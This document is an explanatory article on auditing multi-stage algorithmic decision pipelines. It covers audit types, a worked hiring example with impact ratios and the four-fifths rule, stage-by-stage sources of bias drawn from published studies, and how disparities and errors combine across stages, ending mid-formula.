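# Algorithm audits of multi-stage decision systems: where risk arises and how audits are structured

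## What an algorithm audit is and what a decision pipeline is

An algorithm audit examines an algorithmic system against stated criteria, based on evidence, and ends in a report. Such systems rank job applicants, select benefit claims for fraud checks, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, or choose which videos people see. Few of them decide anything alone. Typically, software scores people, a cut-off removes those with low scores, and a human reviews the rest. A decision pipeline is a sequence of automated and human stages like this that together produce one decision about a person or item. Auditors often examine only one part of a pipeline, and their conclusion can depend on which part they chose.

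### What counts as an audit

Audit criteria are the norms, thresholds or legal duties against which an auditor judges a system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines auditing as systematic evaluation against criteria fixed in advance. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) also requires that the target be a specific, identified system, that the assessors work separately from the engineers who built it, and that the purpose be accountability. These requirements exclude a paper that trains a toy model to study fairness in general, but include a study of the open-source software underneath a commercial exam-proctoring product, because that software stands in for a product in real use.

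Accountability requires more than an audit. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, divides it into the power to demand information, to discuss it and to impose a sanction. Audits mostly supply the information, so their contribution depends heavily on the report. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the report should give the audit's scope, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, how much confidence they deserve, and the conditions under which they hold.

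Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observe in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, so it helps to distinguish audits from a few related activities.

A benchmark evaluation scores a model on a fixed set of test items. The score is not enough to determine what level of performance is acceptable or how the model behaves once an organisation uses it. Benchmarking and auditing do overlap. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes "functional" audits as an extension of benchmarking to deployed systems, and adds "operational" audits for the surrounding infrastructure, such as data collection and logging.

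An impact assessment examines what a system might do to people, often early in development, when the findings can still change the design. Its output is open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) holds that an effective external audit, by contrast, must reach a determination such as pass or fail. Legislators have not kept to this distinction. Cen and Alur's list of laws that require audits includes both New York City's bias audits of hiring tools and a Canadian questionnaire of 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions that federal institutions fill in about their own systems.

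Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard, and an audit may provide the evidence for it. Standards bodies use the word "audit" more narrowly than computer scientists do. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) points out that the International Organization for Standardization reserves it for the assessment of processes and uses "evaluation" for products.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "assurance" rather than "audit" for an examination that runs throughout development and covers both how an organisation built a system and the result. They associate audits with retrospective, punitive checks, though they acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" in this wider sense. The wider sense suits pipelines better because many of the choices that matter in a pipeline, such as where to put a cut-off,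 are made by an organisation and cannot be found inside a model.

### First, second and third parties

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, a contractor or client with a stake in the result examines it, and in a third-party audit, an independent outsider does. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, gives examples of each. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Wilson and Mislove, working as contractors, examined the code of pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, and tested it on deliberately biased data. ProPublica, a news organisation with no tie to Northpointe, analysed risk scores the company sold and showed that they falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

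These labels are used inconsistently. When a company hires a consultancy to audit its product, *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the work as a second-party audit. Cen and Alur would call the consultancy an external auditor, while Birhane and colleagues would call it internal because it has a contract with the company being audited. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that some people would call this a third-party audit, and that by convention uninvited investigations by journalists and academics do not count as audits at all. The company pymetrics paid for a study that its own employees co-wrote, then marketed it as a "third-party audit". Many members of the research community that had accepted the paper protested in an open letter. It is safer to ask who chose the auditor, who paid, and who controls publication.

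### From housing tests to machine learning

Algorithm auditing owes more to social science than to accountancy. Vecchione and colleagues recount that American civic groups worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination in their own communities. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large field experiments in which testers posed as people looking for a home. Researchers matched the testers so closely that landlords had little reason other than race to treat them differently.

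Later studies, called correspondence studies, replaced the testers with fictitious written applications that differ only in some signal, usually a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each and found that applicants with names suggesting they were Black received far fewer callbacks.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed turning the method on internet platforms. Their opening case was older than the web: SABRE, the flight-booking system in which American Airlines pushed its own flights up the results list. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the reason for having built the system, and in 1984 regulators ordered disclosure of the ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern systems. Expert programmers could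 not agree on what even the published part of Reddit's ranking code did, and harmful discrimination might arise from an algorithm and its data in combination. Besides reading code, they described four other designs:

- collecting ordinary users' accounts of what a platform showed them;
- "scraping" results with automated queries;
- using "sock puppets", programs that impersonate users;
- recruiting large numbers of real people as testers, the design they thought most promising.

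They also saw that the politics of auditing would change, because the housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, while an audit of a search engine targets one company, which can fight back.

Companies then began auditing their own systems. In 2020 Raji and other colleagues published an end-to-end framework for internal audits of machine-learning systems, and in 2022 *Who Audits the Auditors?* described first-party audits as common at large technology companies. Academic work also grew. Birhane and colleagues found 341 audit studies in computing venues from 2018 to 2022, though they did not claim the count was complete.

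### A hiring pipeline

Suppose a company advertises a job, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. A vendor, the company that supplies a tool, has sold the employer a model that scores each CV from 0 to 100. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool to make decisions. The vendor trained the model to predict which applicants past recruiters had invited to interview. Those invitations are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, here the ability to do the job.

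The model scores all 2,000 CVs without rejecting any. The employer then rejects those that score below its cut-off of 60. A recruiter reads the remaining CVs and chooses people to interview, and the interviewers decide who gets an offer. Each step is a stage, with its own input, rule and output.

| Stage | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.84 |
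| Recruiter's review | 250 of 500 (50%) | 189 of 420 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Interview | 50 of 250 (20%) | 34 of 189 (18%) | 0.90 |
| Whole pipeline | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) | 0.68 |

The percentages are selection rates, meaning the share of a group's members entering a stage who pass it. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the reference group, usually the group with the highest rate. At the cut-off, it is 42 divided by 50, or 0.84. The cumulative impact ratio is calculated the same way, but with rates measured from entry into the pipeline to its final outcome. Here it is 3.4 divided by 5, or 0.68.

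Only people who pass the earlier stages reach a later one. The recruiter never reads the CVs of the 500 men and 580 women below the cut-off, so the recruiter's selection rates exclude them. An auditor who received only the interview records would see 250 men and 189 women with similar success rates, and could not tell from those records that equal numbers of men and women had applied.

The usual American standard for such ratios is the four-fifths rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection process disadvantages a group. Men pass the cut-off at a rate of 50%, so women need at least 40%, and their 42% meets the rule. The review and the interview also meet it, but the pipeline as a whole does not, because men received 50 offers and women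 received 34, when they would have needed 40. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and its official standing is in doubt. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US employment discrimination regulator has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines.

Impact ratios ignore whether the right people got through. For that an auditor needs error rates, and error rates need some knowledge of the truth. Suppose 400 of the men and 400 of the women could do the job well. The cut-off passes 320 of these men and 280 of these women. Its false negative rate, the share of capable applicants it rejects, is therefore 80 out of 400, or 20%, for men and 120 out of 400, or 30%, for women. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it passes: 180 of 600 men, or 30%, and 140 of 600 women, or about 23%. (In a fraud check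 a "positive" is a person flagged for investigation, so there a false positive is somebody innocent.)

A real employer could not do this calculation from its own files, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Later stages also cannot recover the 120 capable women below the cut-off, however good the recruiter is.

### One component, one stage or the whole chain

Competent, honest auditors of this pipeline can reach different findings because they have different access. An auditor with black-box access to the scoring model can only submit inputs and see outputs. If she changes the names on a batch of CVs and the scores stay the same, she reports no problem. An auditor with white-box access can inspect the model itself, including its code, weights or internal activations. He may learn why it scores as it does, but not where the employer put the cut-off. If the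 employer raised the cut-off from 60 to 75, and 200 men and 140 women passed, the impact ratio would drop from 0.84 to 0.70 with no change to the model. Calculating the 0.68 for the whole chain requires outside-the-box access, which covers the documentation, training data, logs, staff and internal tests surrounding the model.

Vecchione and colleagues describe a dispute over Amazon's face recognition product. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) showed that the product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have used the 99% confidence threshold it recommends for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the default setting of 80%. The two sides disagreed about which threshold to test, not about what the software did at a given threshold. Vecchione and colleagues favour testing systems as people actually use them.

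Older audit studies also missed later stages of the decision. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis by Quillian and co-workers of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest stopped at the callback, although substantial further discrimination happened after it.

Work on AI systems still focuses heavily on individual components. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of responsible-AI measures target the model and 3% target the full system. In their own search, they narrowed 4,259 documents to 58 that treat the integration of a system's parts as a central object of the audit. Nearly two-thirds of those 58 propose or conceptualise an approach rather than apply an existing one. They contrast this with aerospace, where certifiers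 expect evidence at the same level as the fault, so a system-level fault needs a system-level test.

Narrower audits are still useful under that principle. If a recruiter favoured women strongly enough to bring the pipeline's overall ratio back to 1.0, an audit of final outcomes alone would miss a cut-off that turned away capable women at a higher rate than capable men. The federal regulation allows for such cases by letting agencies, in unusual circumstances, ask an employer to evaluate the individual components of its selection process. Narrower audits are also better at locating a cause. The employer in the example could not tell from the figure of 0.68 alone whether to move the cut-off, replace the model or retrain its interviewers.

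## Where risk enters at each stage

To trace a figure like 0.68 to its cause, an auditor needs to know what people decided at each stage and how those decisions can go wrong. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give two invented examples. In the first, a model that detects heart attacks misses more of them in women than in men, and it improves when its developer adds more women's records to the training data. In the second, a model that rates job applicants from their CVs gives women lower ratings. Adding more women to its training data changes nothing, because the model is learning from human ratings that already favour men. Both problems could be called "biased data", but they need different remedies.

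Suresh and Guttag therefore classify harm by where it enters, and name seven sources:

- historical bias: the data describe the world accurately, but the world they describe leads to a harmful model;
- representation bias: the data contain too few examples of some of the people the system will score;
- measurement bias: a feature or label is a poor proxy, or a worse proxy for one group than for another;
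- aggregation bias: one model covers groups for whom the same input means different things;
- learning bias: a choice in training, such as what to optimise, widens gaps in performance;
- evaluation bias: the test data do not resemble the people the system will score;
- deployment bias: people use the system for a problem other than the one its developers meant to solve.

Black, Naidu and colleagues built on this view in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023). They sorted about 300 papers by stage and drew from them a catalogue of design choices. Most of the research concerned statistical modelling. They found very little on whether to build a model at all, and no tool that helps developers see how their preprocessing choices affect bias. Locating the cause of bias is hard even for people with training. When 37 graduate students who had already studied machine learning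 tried it after a lecture on the subject, several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more.

| Stage | What goes in | What people decide | Trace for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A policy or business goal | Which measurable quantity to predict | Proposals, minutes, definition of the outcome variable |
| Data collection | People and existing records | Whom to include, and from what period | Sampling rules, dataset documentation |
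| Labelling | Raw records | What counts as a positive case, and who judges | Instructions to labellers, their disagreements |
| Preprocessing | Labelled data | Which rows to drop, how to fill gaps and encode values | Code, row counts by group before and after each step |
| Features | Cleaned columns | Which columns the model may use | Feature lists, including rejected ones |
| Training | Features and labels | Type of model, what it optimises, how to test it | Configuration files, rejected models, test results |
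| Cut-off | Scores | Which score leads to which action | Settings and the dates on which they changed |
| Deployment | Live cases | Who uses the tool, and for what | Contracts, version and access logs, incident reports |
| Human review | Score and case file | Whether to follow the score | Score displayed, decision, reason for any override |
| Feedback | Past decisions and outcomes | Which of them become training data | Record of the cases an earlier model influenced |

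### Choosing the target

The target is usually a proxy, because no dataset records "need" or "suitability" directly. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

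The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They also had the model's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records, which outside auditors rarely get. They first compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Their costs, however, were nearly the same. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

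The bias arose because the model predicted medical spending rather than medical need. Its inputs excluded race, and it predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year, for reasons that may include barriers to getting care and distrust of the health system. The model therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, and an audit that checked only how well it predicted spending would have missed this.

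To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a programme without the health gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase comes from swapping patients, although Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

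Obermeyer and colleagues separately tested changing the prediction target, which had a smaller effect. They trained three new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

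The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A trial version of the algorithm that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Less obvious choices of target can matter too. Black and colleagues cite work on tax audits in which developers could predict either the amount of misreported tax or whether it exceeded a threshold. This choice greatly changed which taxpayers the model selected. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation.

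That last question also covers systems that do not work. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) mentions the Australian government's "robodebt" system, which looked for overpaid social security benefits. Its main problem was that it often overestimated what people owed, and comparing its error rates between groups would have missed this.

### Collecting and labelling data

A model often performs worst on groups that rarely appear in its training data. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million images, come from the United States, and only 1% come from China. Suresh and Guttag cite tests in which a model trained on ImageNet was significantly worse at recognising bridegrooms, for example, in pictures from Pakistan or India. Medical data can have a similar gap if hospitals hold records only for people whose symptoms seemed serious enough for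 screening. Black and colleagues describe a more mundane fault in Delhi, where a predictive policing system's maps were inconsistent because the police department's licence for its mapping software had expired.

Labels can be wrong in ways that differ between groups. COMPAS, the Northpointe risk tool that ProPublica analysed, uses arrests as a proxy for crime. If police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same conduct there produces more arrests. Diagnosis has the same problem as a proxy for illness if doctors miss a condition more often in one group. Collecting more records does not correct the fault if the new records share it, and Black and colleagues cite experiments in which larger datasets did not always reduce disparities. An auditor can sometimes test a label by comparing it with a second measure of the same thing, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness.

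Collecting more data also increases privacy risk, since every extra field can leak. Protecting privacy can make a model less accurate for small groups. Differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data, also weakens the influence of rare cases. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which this reduced performance on underrepresented data. An auditor who finds lower accuracy for a small group should therefore ask about privacy measures before assuming that the developers neglected the group.

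### Cleaning and preprocessing

Before training, developers delete incomplete rows or fill the gaps, rescale numbers, and turn categories into codes. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) measured how these steps affect bias. They collected 37 pipelines that contained 69 preprocessing stages and used five public datasets. Most of the pipelines came from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions.

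For each stage, they built a copy of the pipeline without it, trained both versions on the same data and compared the predictions. They then counted the people whose prediction the stage had changed for the better, and subtracted those whose prediction it had changed for the worse. Their simplest measure is:

*stage bias = (net improvements ÷ group size) for the disadvantaged group − the same fraction for the advantaged group*

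A score near zero means the stage affects both groups about equally. In one credit-scoring pipeline, a step that kept only the most predictive features changed the ratings of 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men from good credit risk to bad, so it favoured women by 2.5 percentage points.

Deleting incomplete rows added bias. At least one value was missing in 7.4% of rows in the US census dataset and 20.2% of rows in a list of Titanic passengers. Biswas and Rajan point to earlier research showing that records from minority groups often have more gaps, so deletion shrinks groups that are already small. Pipelines that filled the gaps with an average or a common value showed less bias.

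They also applied standard data transformers, ready-made routines for such steps, to plain classifiers one at a time. Resampling, which adds or removes cases to balance the two outcomes, produced the most bias. Keeping only a fixed number of the best features often increased bias too. Rescaling was mostly neutral, but the same rescaling routine favoured opposite groups in two credit pipelines with different classifiers, so a list of "safe" transformers would be unreliable.

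Two of the datasets contain about 1,000 rows or fewer, and their results were unstable. The pipelines are competition entries and research code, so the sizes of the effects may be different in commercial systems. An auditor with access to a commercial system's code and training data can still use the same method, which is to remove a step and run the pipeline again.

Written descriptions are a poor substitute for the code that processes the data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) compares nine articles that use the same bank dataset and notes that most of them treat age as a protected attribute but process it in different ways. A statement that a developer "tested for age bias" could therefore refer to any of several tests.

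### Features and training

Removing race or sex from the inputs does not remove information about them. One of the Titanic pipelines extracted titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from passengers' names as a sign of social status, and this created a large bias between men and women. Removal can also have unwanted effects. At one selective US university, taking race out of the data behind applicant rankings made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit, according to earlier work described by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

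Choosing different features can also be a remedy. Under a 2020 agreement, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examined the lending model of Upstart, a consumer finance company, and found a legally relevant difference between the rates at which it selected Black and white applicants. The investigators then trained models on many combinations of features and found a less discriminatory one that performed slightly worse. But Black and colleagues report that the search took so long that Upstart had updated its model by the time it ended. An audit of a changing system therefore needs to record which version it covers.

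During training, developers choose the type of model and the quantity it optimises. If they optimise overall accuracy, errors on a small group barely affect that figure. If they compress the model so that it needs less computing power, it tends to keep common patterns and lose rare ones. A single model can also make errors on a group that uses the same signals differently. Suresh and Guttag describe work on the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which general language tools could misclassify local rap lyrics as aggressive.

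Arbitrary training choices can change individuals' scores. Lee and colleagues trained two admissions models with the same method, one on a single year of applicants and the other on two years. The models were similarly accurate overall, but 73.2% of later applicants fell in a different tenth of the score range under one model than under the other. Auditors can therefore use the models that developers rejected to check whether a similarly accurate one was less biased than the chosen model.

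### Testing and the cut-off

Simson and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on which design choices matter most. They set out to predict whether low-income Americans have public health insurance, and trained a model for every combination of nine design choices, 61,440 in all. The choices included which features to exclude, how to group ages, which type of model to use and where to put the cut-off.

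Each model was scored by its equalised odds difference, which is the largest gap between any two racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. Scores ranged from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the worst possible) and were only weakly related to accuracy.

How the researchers split the data into training and test sets (balanced by race, by outcome, by both or by neither) explained 37.5% of the variation. The cut-off explained 8.1% on its own, and its interaction with the split explained another 31.3%. No other choice or combination explained as much as 1%. Analysts often rank choices with a regression that assumes each has a separate, additive effect. According to *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), this approach misses such interactions.

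This is one case study, and its smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a few people could greatly change its measure, the largest gap. The study therefore doesn't establish that the train-test split matters most everywhere. The result for the cut-off is easier to generalise because deployers often set the cut-off late, to match the available places or staff, without testing its effect on different groups.

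Simson and colleagues also kept each model fixed and tested it in 28 ways, which differed in whether they merged all minorities into one group, left out small groups or used data from only one region. For 94.5% of the models, the equalised odds difference varied by at least 0.9 across these tests. A vendor could therefore present a discriminatory model as fair by choosing a favourable test. Standard benchmarks can also mislead. Women with dark skin made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of face images, so high scores on them hid how badly commercial products performed on this group.

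### Deployment

A tool that passes its tests can still fail when a deployer uses it for a different purpose. Developers built criminal risk assessments to estimate whether a person would commit another crime, but some courts have used them to help decide the length of a sentence. Suresh and Guttag call such uses "off-label". An auditor will not find them in the model's documentation and has to ask the people who use the model.

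Accuracy can also decline while the software stays the same. One cause is drift, a change over time in the people a system scores or in how their data relate to the outcome. For example, when US universities made admission tests optional during the pandemic, models that relied on test scores lost some of their information. Deployers must decide whether to monitor for drift, how to measure it and how much drift should make them stop using the model. If they keep no monitoring records, an auditor can compare recent inputs and results with those from the original tests.

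Some harm is visible only across several deployers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million job applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. Of the applications from Black candidates, 25.87% went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants by US standards. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended 4% for rejection from all ten. That is more than chance would produce, and an employer could not discover this pattern from its own records.

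Security weaknesses can affect every stage. Someone who can edit the training data or the cut-off can change the decisions. An applicant may also hide keywords in a CV to raise its score. Ordinary bias tests are unlikely to expose any of this, so auditors need access logs and version histories. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public bodies include access to change logs, incident reports and independent testing in their contracts with vendors.

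### Human review

Many deployers rely on a person to catch errors from earlier stages. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes part in every decision, from one "on the loop", who supervises and intervenes only when necessary. Neither label indicates how much the person relies on the score.

Lee and colleagues tested this in a real admissions cycle with 19,545 applications. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each file. The score came from one of the two models described above, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

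The officers were evidently not following the score mechanically. Still, only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a rise of roughly 1.1 percentage points, about a quarter of that rate. The experiment also compared one score with another, so it cannot show whether having a score at all changed decisions. The university used no cut-off, and its officers also read essays and recommendation letters. A recruiter who skims hundreds of CVs may rely on a score much more.

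Reviewers who are independent of the score will not necessarily correct it. In the health-care study, 19.2% of the patients whom doctors and administrators enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference easily explained by chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

Other reviewers have had larger effects, in both directions. Lee and colleagues cite a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Under the algorithm alone, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 20%, and staff narrowed it to 9%. In Kentucky, however, judges overrode a recommended default for bail more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the disparity.

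Reviewers' rate of agreement with a tool is weak evidence of its influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, 70% of the time. They might have made many of the same decisions without it, and in a randomised trial cited by Lee and colleagues, giving judges the tool had little overall effect. In a laboratory study covered in *Man and machine*, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. Most deployers log only the final decision, but to measure influence, an auditor needs the reviewer's judgement before seeing the score, or an experiment that varies what reviewers see.

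### Appeals and feedback

An error does more damage when the person affected cannot get it corrected. The robodebt system left people to prove they did not owe the money. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should check whether people can obtain the relevant information, challenge their data, reach a responsible human and receive a timely remedy. They would also count the time and expense of an appeal as part of the system's performance. A low number of appeals may mean that there are few errors or that few people know how to complain. An auditor can learn more by sampling decisions and following the steps a person would have to take to contest them.

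Past decisions often become training data. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company that counts mistakes by factory workers at several sites. If managers inspect one site more often, they find more mistakes there, which seems to justify still more inspections. A similar feedback loop can occur in the hiring pipeline. If the vendor retrains its model on recent interview invitations, every new positive example will be someone who passed the old cut-off. Unless the vendor has marked which records an earlier version of the model influenced, an auditor cannot separate the effect of recruiters' preferences from that of the model's past scores.

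## How disparities and errors combine across stages

In the hiring example, the impact ratios at the cut-off, the recruiter's review and the interview were 0.84, 0.90 and 0.90. Multiplying them gives 0.68, the ratio for the whole pipeline. Selection rates always combine this way. Errors combine less predictably, because the result depends on whether the stages make the same mistakes and whether they judge people by the same standard.

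### The product rule

If half of a group passes one stage and 40% of those people pass the next, then 20% of the group passes both. Suppose the reference group passes three stages at rates *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and another group passes them at *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃. The cumulative impact ratio is then:

*(b₁ × b₂ × b₃) ÷ (a₁ × a₂ × a₃) = (b₁ ÷ a₁) × (b₂ ÷ a₂) × (b₃ ÷ a₃)*

Each bracket on the right is the impact ratio of one stage, so the cumulative ratio is the product of the stage ratios. This is plain arithmetic and holds whether or not the stages' decisions are related. Here it is with 1,000 applicants in each group:

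| Stage | Group A passed | Group B passed | Stage ratio | Cumulative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 425 of 1,000 (42.5%) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 200 of 500 (40%) | about 145 of 425 (34%) | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 100 of 200 (50%) | about 61 of 145 (42.5%) | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but the pipeline as a whole fails it because Group B gets about 61 jobs and would need 80 to meet it. If three auditors each examined only one stage, all three would report a pass.

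The more stages a pipeline has, the smaller the disparity at each stage must be to keep the same overall ratio. If every stage has a ratio of 0.80, the cumulative ratio is 0.64 after two stages, 0.51 after three and 0.33 after five. To reach 0.80 overall, three equal stages need a ratio of about 0.93 each, and five need about 0.96 each.

Whether a disparity grows or shrinks across stages also depends on how it is measured. In the table, the gap between the groups' selection rates falls from 7.5 percentage points at the first stage to 3.9 points over the whole pipeline (10% against 6.1%), because few people in either group get a job. The ratio between the rates, however, gets worse.

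To use the rule, an auditor has to keep the same reference group at every stage and account for everyone who leaves. That includes candidates who withdraw before the interview as well as those the employer rejects, and withdrawal can have its own impact ratio. If some applicants skip a stage, for instance because an employee referred them, the auditor should calculate each route separately and then add up the people who got through.

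### When a later stage offsets an earlier one

When the selection-rate ratio is below 1 at one stage and above 1 at another, the two disparities offset each other. Suppose a cut-off passes 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, a women-to-men ratio of 0.70. Interviewers then hire 100 of the men who passed (20%) and 100 of the women (28.6%), a ratio of 1.43. The product is 1.00, so the pipeline as a whole shows no disparity.

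Separate reports on each stage can obscure disparities that cancel out across the pipeline, because each report usually uses the group with the highest selection rate as its reference. Suppose women pass one stage at 0.70 times the rate of men, and men pass the interviews at 0.70 times the rate of women. Both reports would show a ratio of 0.70, and multiplying the two would give 0.49, even though the pipeline hires men and women at equal rates.

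Parity in the final results does not help the people the cut-off wrongly rejected. If, as in the hiring example, 400 men and 400 women could do the job well and the cut-off passes 320 of these men and 224 of these women, it rejects 80 capable men and 176 capable women. The interviewers' preference for women helps only women who passed the cut-off. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that balanced final results do not excuse a discriminatory early test. Parity between two large groups can also hide differences within them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, notes that the overall parity between men and women in *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public job service, could hide disparities by age and salary level.

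A later stage can also correct only so much of an earlier disparity, because it cannot pass more than 100% of a group. If interviewers hire 80% of the men they see, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's at that stage is at most 1.25, so a first-stage ratio of 0.70 can rise only to 0.875 overall.

An organisation can aim for parity at every stage or only at the end. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) call these "local" and "global" fairness in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*. They prove that exact parity at every stage guarantees parity overall. Parity overall does not guarantee parity at every stage, because the ratios at different stages can cancel out. Since local fairness is stricter, it can reduce precision, the share of selected people who turn out to be suitable.

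In two-stage pipelines built from three standard datasets, the most precise selection required to be fair only at the end had up to 1.6 times the precision of the most precise one required to be fair at both stages. But requiring fairness only at the end could leave the first stage very unfair, with a score of up to 0.6 on a measure where 0 means no unfairness.

The results depended on when the decision-maker learned the sensitive attribute, such as sex. If it was visible from the start, requiring fairness at both stages usually reduced precision only slightly. If it stayed hidden until the second stage, a selection that was fair at the end was usually close to fair at the first stage too. Emelianov and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows exactly how every feature relates to suitability, which real employers do not, so the direction of these results is more useful than their size.

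### How errors combine

Suppose a benefit claim goes through three stages, each of which handles 95% of claims correctly, and the outcome is right only if all three stages are right. If the errors are independent, meaning a mistake at one stage doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the pipeline is right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases. If all three stages fail on the same claims, the figure is 95%. If no two stages fail on the same claim, it is 85%.

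Shared errors therefore do little harm in this chain, and even help. They are much more dangerous when stages exist to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 5% of faulty decisions, and a single objection is enough to stop one. If their errors are independent, about one in 8,000 faulty decisions gets past all three. If they all miss the same ones, one in 20 gets through.

Stages that filter people also trade one kind of error for another. If two screens each pass 80% of capable applicants and 30% of unsuitable ones, requiring applicants to pass both lets through 64% of the capable and 9% of the unsuitable. Requiring them to pass at least one lets through 96% and 51%. The economists Sah and Stiglitz derived this trade-off in the 1980s for firms choosing projects. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that their formulas require the screens' decisions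 to be independent.

In some pipelines, later stages use the results of earlier ones. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a test of AI agents on staged scientific investigations, one model got 81–85% of first stages right but only 38% of eighth stages, although the later stages were no harder in isolation.

### What shared errors change

Arbuzov's paper offers a way to calculate the effect of shared errors. His "decision circuit" is a mathematical model of people or programs that judge candidates in linked stages. Each evaluator's score has three components:

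*score = true quality + bias + noise*

Noise is new at every judgement. Bias stays with the evaluator, and part of it may be common to all evaluators or to those who sit on the same panel. An employer might try to remove both by averaging several evaluators' scores. If there are *k* evaluators, the variance of each one's bias is *σ*², and the correlation between any two evaluators' biases is *ρ*, then:

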